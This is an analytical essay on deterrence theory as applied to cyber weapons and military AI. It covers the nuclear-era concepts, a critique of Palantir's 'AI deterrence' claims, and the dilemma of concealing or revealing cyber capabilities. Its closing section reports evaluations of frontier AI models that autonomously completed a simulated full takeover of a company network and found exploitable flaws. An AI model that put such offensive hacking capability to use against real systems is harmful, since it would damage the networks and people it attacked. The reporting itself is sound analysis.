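# Deterrence theory applied to software and artificial intelligence

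## What deterrence is and what it requires

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect failure or unacceptable consequences. The practice is ancient, but the theory dates from the nuclear age. Between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, a small group of strategists in the United States, including Bernard Brodie, William Kaufmann, Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling, asked how a country could use weapons it hoped never to fire. Later scholars applied their ideas to conventional wars and, after September 2001, to terrorists and so-called rogue states. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes an emerging fifth wave of this scholarship, which deals with cyberspace and artificial intelligence (AI). It is an open question how much of the theory applies to software, and the answer differs from one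 part of the theory to another.

The political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke defined deterrence as persuading an opponent that the costs or risks of what he might do outweigh the benefits. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) applies this definition to weapons that choose their own targets. Deterrence in this sense depends on the opponent's estimate of those costs, risks and benefits. A strong defender can fail to deter an opponent who does not know of its strength or doubts that the defender would use it. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), deterrence likewise requires both a presumed ability to hit back and an enemy who drops his plan because he understands that this ability exists, or might exist.

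### Compellence, defence and attack

Threats can also make an opponent act. Schelling called this "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. The US Army brigade that went to West Berlin in 1961 was a deterrent, because the Soviet Union could satisfy the United States by staying where it was. President Truman used compellence in June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and refused to leave. He told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley, and the French withdrew.

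Deterrence and compellence differ in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road deters others from driving through, because any collision would be their choice. A driver who threatens to ram a parked car to make it move has to go so fast that only the other driver can prevent the crash. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and its maker hopes never to carry it out. A compellent threat needs a deadline and a clear stopping point, since "go back" doesn't specify how far. The threatener also often has to begin the punishment and continue until the opponent yields, so it must be able to withstand the strain for that long.

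Deterrence and compellence overlap. Schelling noted that a threat to make an opponent stop something it is already doing, such as overflights or support for insurgents, partly resembles compellence because the opponent must change course. Chinese strategists, according to Sacks, tend to merge the two ideas, and some have written about using limited force to deter. Lonergan cites Dima Adamsky's work on Russian thinking, in which deterrence continues through peace and war. A step that one government intends as a deterrent can therefore look to another like the start of a conflict.

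Defence means physically beating off an attack. British fighters defended the country in 1940 by shooting down German bombers, and this did not depend on what the bomber crews expected. Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that this kind of force works against weeds and floods as well as armies. Coercion, however, works only on someone who has something to lose, sees the harm coming and can avoid it by giving way.

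A state that launches a preventive or pre-emptive attack no longer trusts deterrence to protect it. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, to keep Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, from getting them. A pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. The textbook case is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue about whether Egypt was going to attack.

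### Denial and punishment

A defender can deter an opponent by leading it to expect that an unwanted act will probably fail, which is called deterrence by denial, or to fear further consequences even if the act succeeds, which is called deterrence by punishment. Air defences around a city are a form of denial, while missiles that can reach the attacker's own cities are a means of punishment. To deter attacks on its servers by denial, a company might repair known flaws promptly and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. Punishment for such attacks might include sanctions, criminal charges or a counter-attack.

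*Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) established the terms "denial" and "punishment" in the literature. The book set out to join deterrence and defence, which strategists had treated separately. Denial serves both, because forces that could defeat an attack also discourage it, and they remain useful if deterrence fails. Punishment lacks this second use because, as Schelling wrote, inflicting suffering directly gains nothing and saves nothing. Once an attack has happened, the defender may have good reason not to carry out the punishment it threatened, and the attacker can foresee this. The defender has no comparable reason to leave its air defences off during an attack.

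Denial also has a weakness, because opponents learn. *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021) describes how the European Union used AI to intercept more people smugglers in the Mediterranean. The smugglers responded by sending out misleading mobile phone data to fool the tracking. This took effort, which counts in favour of denial, but it also made them more skilful opponents.

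### Capability, willingness, communication and assurance

Kaufmann and Schelling both insisted that owning a weapon is not enough to deter an opponent, who must also believe that the owner is committed to using it. Schelling's example was a character in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who makes explosives for anarchists in London. The police know who he is but leave him alone because he carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps a hand on the detonator. The chemist explains that the explosive protects him only because the police believe he would set it off.

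The explosive is his capability, meaning the technical means to carry out the threat, as the other side perceives them. His readiness to die is willingness, also called resolve or will. Credibility is the degree to which the other side believes in both. Willingness is usually harder to establish, since carrying out a threat tends to hurt the threatener as well. Ellsberg argued in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, that this harm makes most threats inherently somewhat implausible. Schelling thought the problem was small when a country defends its own territory and large when it defends anything beyond it. He wrote that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. Strategists call the protection of allies extended deterrence, and much of the theory of commitments and costly signals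 (statements or acts that a less determined actor would find too burdensome to imitate) is about how to make it believable.

The opponent must also receive the threat and understand it. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said publicly that the United States could absorb a Soviet surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet target system, his statement was itself part of the deterrent. The defender, in turn, has to know what the opponent values, or it may threaten something the opponent would gladly give up.

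Assurance, the promise not to carry out the threat if the other side complies, is the requirement people most easily forget. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only because it implies that whoever stops will not be shot. A target who expected to be shot either way would have no reason to stop. Deterrence usually provides this assurance by itself, since every day that the opponent stays back and nobody shoots confirms it. Assurance is harder to give in compellence, because a state that has just yielded a mile under threat has little evidence about whether a demand for the next mile will follow.

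### The basic inequality

Ellsberg modeled these relations as a small game in which the victim of a threat can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the outcome or punish. Wikipedia's article *Deterrence theory* gives the usual shorthand for the victim's side, which is that a threat works when the loss multiplied by its probability exceeds the gain multiplied by its probability. Rearranging this inequality gives a threshold.

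Suppose that a challenger is thinking about some act. It gains *G* if the defender does not carry out the threat and loses *C* if the defender does. Let *c* be the challenger's belief, as a probability, that the defender can act, and *w* its belief that the defender will. If the two beliefs are independent, the challenger puts the chance of retaliation at *c* × *w*. Holding back leaves it with zero. The threat then deters when acting has a negative expected value:

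(1 − *c* × *w*) × *G* − (*c* × *w*) × *C* < 0

which rearranges to

***c* × *w* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)**

*C* is a net loss. If the challenger keeps its prize despite the punishment, as it may under a pure punishment threat, then *C* is the harm minus the prize, and the right-hand side is the prize divided by the harm.

The numbers below are hypothetical. Each percentage is the point at which the challenger is indifferent, so deterrence requires a slightly higher percentage.

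| | *G* | *C* | Required *c* × *w* | Required *w* if *c* is 90% | Required *w* if *c* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large threat | 10 | 90 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| Small threat | 10 | 5 | 67% | 74% | out of reach |

With a loss nine times the gain, a one-in-ten chance of retaliation is enough. This is why nuclear threats can deter even when few people think that anyone would carry them out. Brodie (1959), in *The Anatomy of Deterrence*, made much the same point about total war from the American point of view, that a large chance of disaster is enough to deter without certainty. If the loss is half the gain, the chance has to be about two in three, and if it is a tenth of the gain, the chance has to be 91%, so a defender that can do only modest harm needs retaliation to be nearly certain. The last column of the table also shows that willingness cannot make up for every doubt about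 capability. If the challenger thinks there is an even chance that the defender's weapon works, no amount of resolve will bring the product of capability and willingness up to 67%.

The inequality does not include the defender's own losses. Schelling called it a paradox of deterrence that how much a threat would hurt its maker need not matter if the opponent believes it, as when a person stops a truck by stepping in front of it. The defender's losses affect the inequality only through *w*, because a challenger that sees how much retaliation would hurt the defender has reason to doubt that it will come.

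The model makes two assumptions. The first is that the challenger is risk-neutral, which means that it weighs a 10% chance of losing 90 the same as a certain loss of 9. A cautious government would be deterred at a lower probability of retaliation than the formula gives, and a risk-seeking one only at a higher probability. The second assumption is that the challenger's beliefs about the defender's capability and willingness are independent. If a defender hesitates because it distrusts its own weapon, capability and willingness rise and fall together, and multiplying them understates the true chance of retaliation. Ellsberg warned more generally that the payoffs are themselves subjective estimates, so successful blackmail is an art rather than an exercise in logic. The inequality is useful for seeing whether a change strengthens or weakens deterrence, but not for forecasting.

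The calculation also assumes full assurance, since it sets the value of holding back at zero. Suppose the challenger instead expects to suffer the same loss *C* with probability *q* even if it behaves. The threshold becomes (*G* + *q* × *C*) / (*G* + *C*). In the large-threat case, a *q* of 30% raises the required probability from 10% to 37%. When *q* reaches 100%, so does the threshold, and no threat can deter because the challenger has nothing left to protect by complying. The same logic applies to pre-emption. Schelling warned that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner.

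### Nuclear deterrence as the standard of comparison

Writers on cyber weapons and AI use nuclear deterrence as their standard of comparison. It is a good one because it meets the requirements for deterrence unusually well. The potential loss is enormous, and the capability is hard to mistake. Joe Burton, a New Zealand security scholar whom Wilner and colleagues interviewed, said that Cold War deterrence was effective "because we knew what a nuclear explosion looked like." Tests made each new weapon known to the world. Bombers, silos and submarines are large physical objects. From the 1960s on, each side could photograph the other's launchers from space, and in the arms treaties of the 1970s the two sides agreed on how many there should be.

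Numbers of weapons alone do not deter, however. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) makes the best-known argument for this. A force deters an attack only if it can strike back after suffering one, which Wohlstetter called a capability to "strike second". Weapons that the enemy can destroy on the ground do not add to this capability. Many people at the time believed instead that a stalemate would follow automatically once both superpowers had nuclear weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere had claimed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to make aggression folly, even against ten thousand Soviet missiles. To test this claim, Wohlstetter assumed that the bombers were spread over ten sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater itself. He put the odds that one of them would survive at about one in a million.

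A second-strike force, on his account, has to get over six hurdles:

- run for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms
- survive the enemy's attack
- make the decision to retaliate and pass it on
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel
- get through the air defences
- destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered, dispersed or evacuated

These hurdles make up *c* in the inequality. If a weapon had an independent 90% chance of clearing each of the six, it would clear them all about 53% of the time. A large force makes up for such losses because only some of its weapons need to arrive. But a failure at the third hurdle, where leaders decide and orders go out, can stop every weapon at once.

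In the following decade both superpowers put missiles into hardened silos and into submarines that the other could not reliably find. When each of two rivals can destroy the other even after absorbing its best first strike, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction, neither gains anything by striking first. This condition came about by design and at great expense, and the transparency that now seems natural was missing at the beginning. Wohlstetter pointed out that the columnist Joseph Alsop had overstated the number of American bomber bases in the NATO countries by a factor of more than ten. The Nobel physicist P. M. S. Blackett wrote in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely, but two years later everyone knew that such warheads were coming. Comparing today's software with the nuclear balance of the 1970s therefore means comparing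 a young technology with a mature arrangement.

### The objection from misperception

The inequality assumes a challenger who reads signals correctly and weighs the likely losses. From the 1970s on, political scientists who studied actual crises doubted that leaders do either. Robert Jervis argued that statesmen tend to interpret new signals to fit what they already believe, so they may mistake a warning for a bluff or a precaution for a provocation. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, stress that leaders vary in their tolerance of risk and their emotional self-control, and that none of them can be sure what the opposing leader is thinking.

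Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein's *Deterrence and the Cold War* applies the criticism to the Cold War, the central case. It records the view that memories of the Second World War, and the knowledge that even a conventional war would be far worse, were what restrained the superpowers. It also reports a harsher charge, that each new generation of weapons convinced the other side of hostile intentions and sometimes provoked the aggression it was supposed to prevent. On that view, the peace lasted in spite of deterrence. The dispute is hard to settle because, when no war happens, deterrence may have prevented one or nobody may have wanted one.

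Defenders of the theory answer that deterrence needs an opponent who takes likely losses into account, not a perfectly rational one. Schelling set a low minimum: the opponent must be able to hear the threat, understand it and control himself. A challenger who meets that minimum can miscalculate a good deal and still back away from a large enough danger. The threatener may even gain from seeming less than rational. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba with a full retaliatory response on the Soviet Union, which went against his own policy of keeping responses in proportion. Schelling thought a government would more readily choose such a reaction on impulse than after reflection, but he still found it "not entirely incredible".

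The reply works better for large threats than for small ones. Where a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to deter, a leader can misjudge that chance badly and still decide to hold back, but a threat that needs 67% leaves little room for error. The reply also does not answer the charge of provocation, which is about assurance. In the large-threat case, suppose a build-up raises the rival's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 20% to 30%, but also persuades it that there is a 30% chance of being attacked even if it holds back. The threat is now more credible, but the chance of retaliation needed to deter the rival has risen from 10% to 37%, so a rational rival that was holding back now has reason to act.

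### Where AI enters

AI is a general-purpose technology, so Lonergan likens it more to electricity than to a nuclear weapon. It can enter a deterrent relationship in three places.

AI can be the means of a threat. A state may threaten to use it to break into a rival's networks, guide drones or find the rival's hidden forces. The doubt here is mostly about *c*, because software has no equivalent of a test explosion. Lonergan points out that software is especially hard to demonstrate because it is opaque and there is an incentive to keep it secret.

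AI can also be part of the decision, either by advising a leader in a crisis or by holding the authority to fire. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of unmanned vessels that the defender has set to engage autonomously anything that comes within a certain distance. If the machines are reliable and the approaching fleet knows how they will behave, the blockade works as a tripwire, and the fleet doesn't have to consider whether a human commander would back down. Delegating the decision this way can raise *w*, but it can also damage assurance, because an opponent who wants to comply must trust that somebody can still call the machines off.

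Finally, AI can be the object of a threat, as when one state warns another not to use or build it. Under the 2025 proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for example, states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The first difficulty is the size of the expected gain, *G*. Lonergan doubts that any threat would dissuade a government that believes a future AI system will bring it an enormous strategic advantage. The inequality supports her doubt, because as *G* grows against a fixed loss, the required probability of retaliation approaches certainty.

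## The claim that software will replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence

Some advocates of military AI expect it to replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence. The best known are Alexander Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs. Their book *The Technological Republic* (2025) argues that Silicon Valley has a duty to help defend the country that made it rich. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary on X, *The Technological Republic, in brief*. The twelfth point is that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and a new era of deterrence "built on A.I." is about to begin.

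The summary gives no reasons for this, but the book and Karp's other statements supply them. Together they make the following argument:

- Western nuclear threats have lost credibility, because it is implausible that a democracy would use the weapons.
- Military power now depends on software.
- Adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Western countries do.
- To deter them, Western countries must therefore build such weapons too, and convince adversaries that they would use them.

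Karp made the point about nuclear weapons in a New York Times interview in August 2024. Fortune quoted him as saying that the nuclear deterrent is "actually less effective" now, because the West is very unlikely to use such a weapon and its adversaries might. The other steps appear in *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023), an essay by Karp that shares whole passages with the book. In it, he wrote that hard power in this century "will be built on software", that adversaries "will proceed", and that a durable peace often comes only from a credible threat of war. He cited Schelling for the idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power. His conclusion is consistent with orthodox deterrence theory in asking for both capability and willingness, but it leaves out assurance. None of the 22 points deals with what an adversary would gain by holding back.

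Palantir would profit if governments accepted the argument. Karp acknowledged in the essay that the company "has a stake in this debate", because American and allied forces use its software to select targets and plan missions. In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), submitted to the US Senate, he noted that only $1.8 billion of the Pentagon's $842 billion budget request, about 0.2%, was for AI. He recommended raising the share to 1% and requiring the Pentagon to buy commercial AI software wherever a suitable product existed. He told Fox News Digital that the way to prevent a war with China was to "ramp up" Palantir and defence start-ups, according to The Blaze's *These AI companies are leading the charge in reshaping warfare*.

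Much of the criticism of the summary concerned its politics, since it also calls for universal national service and describes some cultures as regressive. The populism researcher Cas Mudde called it "Technofascism pure", as DW reported in *Palantir* (2026). The philosopher Étienne Brown described it as "an exercise in motivated reasoning" in the University of Ottawa's *Technofascism*. Karp's word alone is weak evidence for the premises because he has a commercial motive, though that motive doesn't make them false.

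### Are Western nuclear threats losing their force?

Karp's remark is about *w*, the belief that the defender will act, which can be low without making a nuclear threat useless. If *p* stands for *c* × *w*, the basic inequality also shows how large the loss *C* must be relative to the gain *G*:

***C* / *G* > (1 − *p*) / *p***

| Chance of retaliation, as the challenger sees it | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
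|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

If "very unlikely" means, for example, a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation, the threat should still deter a government from seizing a strip of its neighbour's territory, because losing its major cities would cause a loss far more than nineteen times the value of that territory. Karp's premise is stronger for small attacks, where the challenger can judge the chance of nuclear retaliation to be close to zero. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, presumably because it did not expect Britain to use them over islands with fewer than two thousand inhabitants.

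The remark is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the atomic age is ending. If adversaries might use their nuclear weapons, those weapons still deter the West. Better drones would not change this and might increase the nuclear danger, because a nuclear-armed state losing a conventional war would have more reason to threaten escalation. States that feel outmatched in conventional forces tend to rely on nuclear weapons, as NATO did in the 1950s when it doubted it could match the Soviet army. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* attributes Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, partly to Russian fears about the credibility of its own deterrent. The article advises American officials to tone down talk of AI wonder weapons because such talk could intensify a nuclear competition with two major rivals at once.

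Recent events do not suggest that nuclear weapons are becoming less important in world politics. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) judged that every nuclear challenge was "trending in the wrong direction". According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the Bulletin has since moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The clock reflects a panel's opinion and also takes account of dangers other than nuclear war. Rising nuclear danger is compatible with Karp's claim that nuclear deterrence works less well than it did, but hard to reconcile with the larger claim that the age of nuclear deterrence is over.

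### Does a usable weapon deter better?

In 1954 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced a policy that became known as massive retaliation, under which the United States might answer even a local attack with nuclear weapons. The strategist William Kaufmann objected that opponents would not believe a threat of nuclear war over a minor attack. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response", which meant meeting a conventional attack with conventional forces first and keeping nuclear weapons in reserve. Some West European governments feared that a large conventional build-up would suggest to Moscow that the United States hoped to fight a war in Europe without risking its own cities.

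The argument for AI weapons is largely Kaufmann's, with drones in place of armoured divisions. The table supports it for limited attacks, because if the attacker thinks retaliation is 80% likely, the defender needs to inflict a net loss of only a quarter of what the attacker hopes to gain.

Deterring with conventional weapons is difficult because a challenger can doubt how much it would lose. John Mearsheimer found in *Conventional Deterrence* (1983) that such deterrence tends to fail when the attacker thinks it can win quickly. A general may well hope to jam or decoy a swarm of drones, but can't hope to stop a hydrogen bomb that has already arrived. Hartung (2025), in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy*, lists earlier technologies that he thinks disappointed their backers, including the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, President Reagan's missile shield and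 the networked warfare of the 1990s. Either the technology failed, or opponents found cheap countermeasures, or morale and local knowledge decided the war. Hartung predicts that AI weapons will fare no better. Three cases can't establish that, and precision-guided bombs, part of his third example, are now standard equipment, but the cases do show why an attacker might gamble that a new weapon will fail.

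Usable weapons also make assurance harder. Hartung warns that governments may go to war more readily when machines do the fighting and few of their own soldiers are at risk. A rival who shares this view will find the threat more believable, but will also be more afraid of being attacked even if it complies. Nuclear weapons mostly avoid this problem because their owners have strong reasons not to use them unprovoked.

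A force of drones and missiles may therefore be better than a nuclear threat at deterring a blockade or a small land grab. It is a poor substitute for nuclear weapons in deterring a nuclear attack, because it would struggle to threaten a comparable loss. In his Senate statement, Karp made the more modest claim that AI would improve America's ability to deter threats and to defeat them if deterrence failed, which is much easier to defend than the twelfth point of the summary.

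### What software adds to a threat

When Karp and Zamiska write about AI weaponry, they mostly mean hardware. In a Semafor excerpt from the book, they define it as "the unmanned drone swarms and robots that will dominate the coming battlefield". Karp's Senate statement likewise describes software as a way to magnify an existing military advantage. Software can connect separately built weapons systems, detect unusual ship movements, predict when equipment will break down and speed up planning. Cyberattacks are the exception, because the software itself does the damage.

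Radar played a similar part in 1940. It made Britain's small fighter force much more effective by directing it to the German bombers, but it could not have stopped them without the fighters. Palantir's best-known military product, the targeting system Maven, shortens the time between identifying a target and attacking it. In the inequality, this raises *c*, and it matters most for denial, since a faster defence can stop more attacks. It does little to raise *w*, because a government that hesitates to fire a missile will probably still hesitate when software has picked the target.

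Spagnuolo, in *The Palantir Manifesto and the New Grammar of Hybrid Warfare*, takes the opposite view, that deterrence today is a "predictive algorithm" which can paralyse an adversary's thinking. He gives no example of an adversary whom an algorithm has deterred. More usefully, he points out that a country whose forces depend on proprietary code that a company constantly updates has given up some control over those forces. Carneiro, in *The Algorithmic Deterrent*, raises the same issue for states without "algorithmic independence". Such a state's adversary would have to estimate whether the supplier, and the supplier's own government, would keep the software running in a war. This resembles the old French doubt about American protection, except that a private company is now part of the calculation.

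Software is harder to demonstrate than a bomb, and a state that demonstrates it risks revealing how to defeat it. Its effects may also appear slowly. The Modern War Institute notes that earlier general-purpose technologies took years or decades to spread, so an opponent may not notice when a rival's software has become good enough to change the military balance.

### What follows if rivals build AI weapons anyway?

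If Karp is right that adversaries will build AI weapons regardless of what the United States does, American restraint would gain nothing and might leave American forces behind, which is a reason to arm. But it would also mean that American weapons cannot dissuade adversaries from building their own, and can at most deter adversaries from using them.

The premise also conflicts with another of the book's aims. Hartung quotes a passage in which Karp and Zamiska call for a new Manhattan Project so that the United States and its allies can "retain exclusive control" of the most sophisticated battlefield AI. If adversaries will proceed regardless, exclusive control is unlikely to last. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States did, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

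Arms control is possible even when rivals build weapons. The American and Soviet agreements of 1972 capped missile launchers that both sides already had in large numbers, and restricted missile defences that both were developing. The inevitability of a weapon is therefore a good reason not to rely on a general ban, but a weak argument against limiting particular uses. The United States and China have both committed to keeping nuclear decisions under human control, although the Modern War Institute notes that terms such as "humans in the loop" lack a clear definition. Karp wants technical and legal "guardrails" on AI's ability to connect itself to power grids and defence networks, but these would be rules that a country makes for its own systems, and he does not propose negotiating them with adversaries.

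The premise may also be wrong, because China's pace may depend partly on what the United States does. If so, an American build-up would help produce the weapons it was meant to counter. Neither government can easily test this, since each sees only how the other behaves during the race. A cautious government could reasonably arm as insurance and also negotiate over the most dangerous uses.

### What would count as evidence?

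According to the fourteenth point of the summary, American power has brought nearly a century without a great-power war. The period since 1945 is closer to eighty years, and American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. More importantly, nuclear weapons existed for almost all of that period, so it provides no evidence about whether AI deters.

To show that AI-enabled forces had deterred an attack, a historian would need evidence, such as minutes, intercepted messages or later testimony, that a government had seriously considered attacking, knew about those forces and held back because of them. The historian would also need some reason to think that the same ships and missiles would not have been enough without the software. This condition is the hardest to meet, because the software and the hardware are introduced together.

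The wars of the 2020s offer only partial evidence. Karp has pointed to drones in Ukraine as a sign of what is coming, but Russia invaded in 2022 and kept fighting, so the war mainly shows what drones can do in battle. Events in the Black Sea are stronger evidence. After Ukrainian missiles and naval drones sank several Russian ships, Russia moved much of its fleet from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, farther from Ukraine. This looks like deterrence by denial within a war, although it followed repeated attacks and human operators steered many of the drones. DW reports that Maven provided data for numerous airstrikes in the war against Iran, which is evidence of the software's capability but not that fear of it deterred anyone.

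Defence ministries' claims about AI have mostly concerned speed and effectiveness. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" in the nuclear command system, as the Modern War Institute records. In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. These are plans and expectations, not evidence about any opponent's decisions. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, linking sensors to weapons at a cost of about £1 billion. Alongside the review, the government committed £15 billion to its nuclear warhead programme, so it evidently expects AI to work alongside nuclear deterrence.

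## Capability: showing it without losing it

A capability deters only if the opponent believes that it exists and works, so a secret weapon deters nobody. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate this with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth in response to an American nuclear attack, but has not yet told anyone when a rogue American general sends his bombers. The Soviet leaders could have announced the machine without making it less effective. A government that has found a flaw in its rival's missile-control software is in a harder position, because revealing this would prompt the rival to look for the flaw and repair it.

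Most weapons benefit from surprise but still work once the enemy knows about them. A bomb design, for example, works as well after a test as before it. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Lindsay and Gartzke argue that nuclear powers can therefore advertise their weapons, while states with cyber weapons usually have to hide them. They conclude that offensive cyber operations are better used than threatened, and that the opposite is true of nuclear weapons. In the basic inequality, a nuclear test raises *c*, the challenger's belief that the defender can act. Displaying a software capability also shows that it exists, but creates doubt about whether it still works.

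A state with such a capability can hide it, announce it without proof or demonstrate it. Any state could easily make the same announcement, so the opponent may not believe it. A demonstration is more convincing but reveals more about the capability. Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, quoted in ClearanceJobs (2013), thought the most obvious proof was to break into the enemy's system, leave a calling card and hope that someone passes it on to the country's leaders. But a calling card also alerts the victim's engineers, who can then look for how the intruder got in. The same problem affects AI that detects threats. Richard Pinch, a former adviser at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told Wilner and colleagues that disclosure would mean "educating the adversary" on what to watch for.

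### When states reveal secret weapons

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states sometimes reveal capabilities of this kind, depending on whether the state has a substitute for the capability and how easily the opponent could counter it. Scholars have tended to assume that states always hide them, which would make deterrence more likely to fail because each side may overrate its chances in a war when it can't see what the other has.

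| | Opponent could counter it quickly | Opponent would need years |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Conceal | Unclear |
| State has substitutes | Unclear | Reveal |

Canopy Wing, an American programme known from East German intelligence sources, fits the top left of the table. It was allegedly meant to disrupt Soviet command of military forces, including nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily. The United States kept it secret. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist a burdensome change to their procedures.

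A capability can move from one part of the table to another. In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines, which gave it rare warning of a major war. It kept this secret because it thought the Soviet Union could easily respond. John Walker's spy ring gave the secret away, and Moscow built longer-range missiles so that its submarines could stay in protected waters near home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of this ability, and its admirals discussed it openly in Congress because they had become confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines even if the Soviets knew why they needed them. Austin Long judged in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that these later disclosures were fairly effective in shaping the arms competition, which is a narrower claim than that they prevented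 an attack.

Long also thought that disclosure is usually of limited use in a crisis, when a government might most want to deter. A rival that backs down in a territorial dispute after seeing what the defender can do to its systems can repair them and return in two years. Disclosure works better in peacetime if the state can lock in what it gains, for instance by steering a rival's spending for a decade. In an all-out war, a government will use the capability rather than disclose it.

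A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let Soviet intelligence learn that American stealth aircraft were effective, but apparently fed it false details about the technology. Green and Long cite a CIA assessment from 1988 that found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly argues that a navy can show that it can hit ships at a certain distance without publishing its missile's design. He adds that total secrecy also has a military drawback, since a force that never practises with a weapon may use it badly.

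This middle course is harder with software because an attack can leave code behind for the victim to study, whereas an aircraft that returns to base leaves much less.

### The choice in numbers

Suppose a challenger would gain 10 from an attack but lose 30 if the defender retaliated. To deter the attack, the chance of retaliation must exceed 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. If the challenger puts the defender's willingness to retaliate, *w*, at 80%, it must put the defender's capability, *c*, above 25% / 80%, or about 31%.

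If the defender reveals the capability and the demonstration leaves no doubt that it existed, the challenger's *c* is the chance that it still works once revealed.

| Defender's choice | *c* | *c* × *w* | Is the challenger deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the capability | 20% | 16% | No |
| Reveals it, with a 25% chance of survival | 25% | 20% | No |
| Reveals it, with a 50% chance of survival | 50% | 40% | Yes |

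The middle row is the worst outcome for the defender, because it has failed to deter the attack and its capability now has a 75% chance of being useless in the war that follows.

These figures depend on the challenger not knowing whether its repairs have worked. If it knew, it would attack whenever they had worked and hold back otherwise. The capability with a 50% chance of survival would then deter only half the time, while the one with a 25% chance would deter a quarter of the time instead of never. A defender whose capability is likely to survive should therefore want the challenger to stay unsure.

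Having several ways in also helps. Suppose that any one of them alone could cause the loss of 30, and that each has an independent 10% chance of surviving the challenger's repairs. The chance that at least one still works is 27% with three, which is too low, but 34% with four, which is enough.

### Does frontier AI escape the dilemma?

An AI model that finds software flaws could give a state many ways to break into systems, and demonstrating this ability doesn't reveal which flaws it has found. In 2021, Wilner and colleagues called for an AI equivalent of an open weapons test, meaning a demonstration that would not undermine the technology itself. Published evaluations of the newest models come fairly close to this.

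The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts that Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for public release and gave access to about 50 industry partners through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A foreign government could learn from these results that such a model exists, but not which of its own computers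 are vulnerable.

In September 2026 OpenAI classified its model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had used that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. A company's rating of its own product is weaker evidence than an outside test, but OpenAI's claim is more believable because it restricted a product it could otherwise sell more widely.

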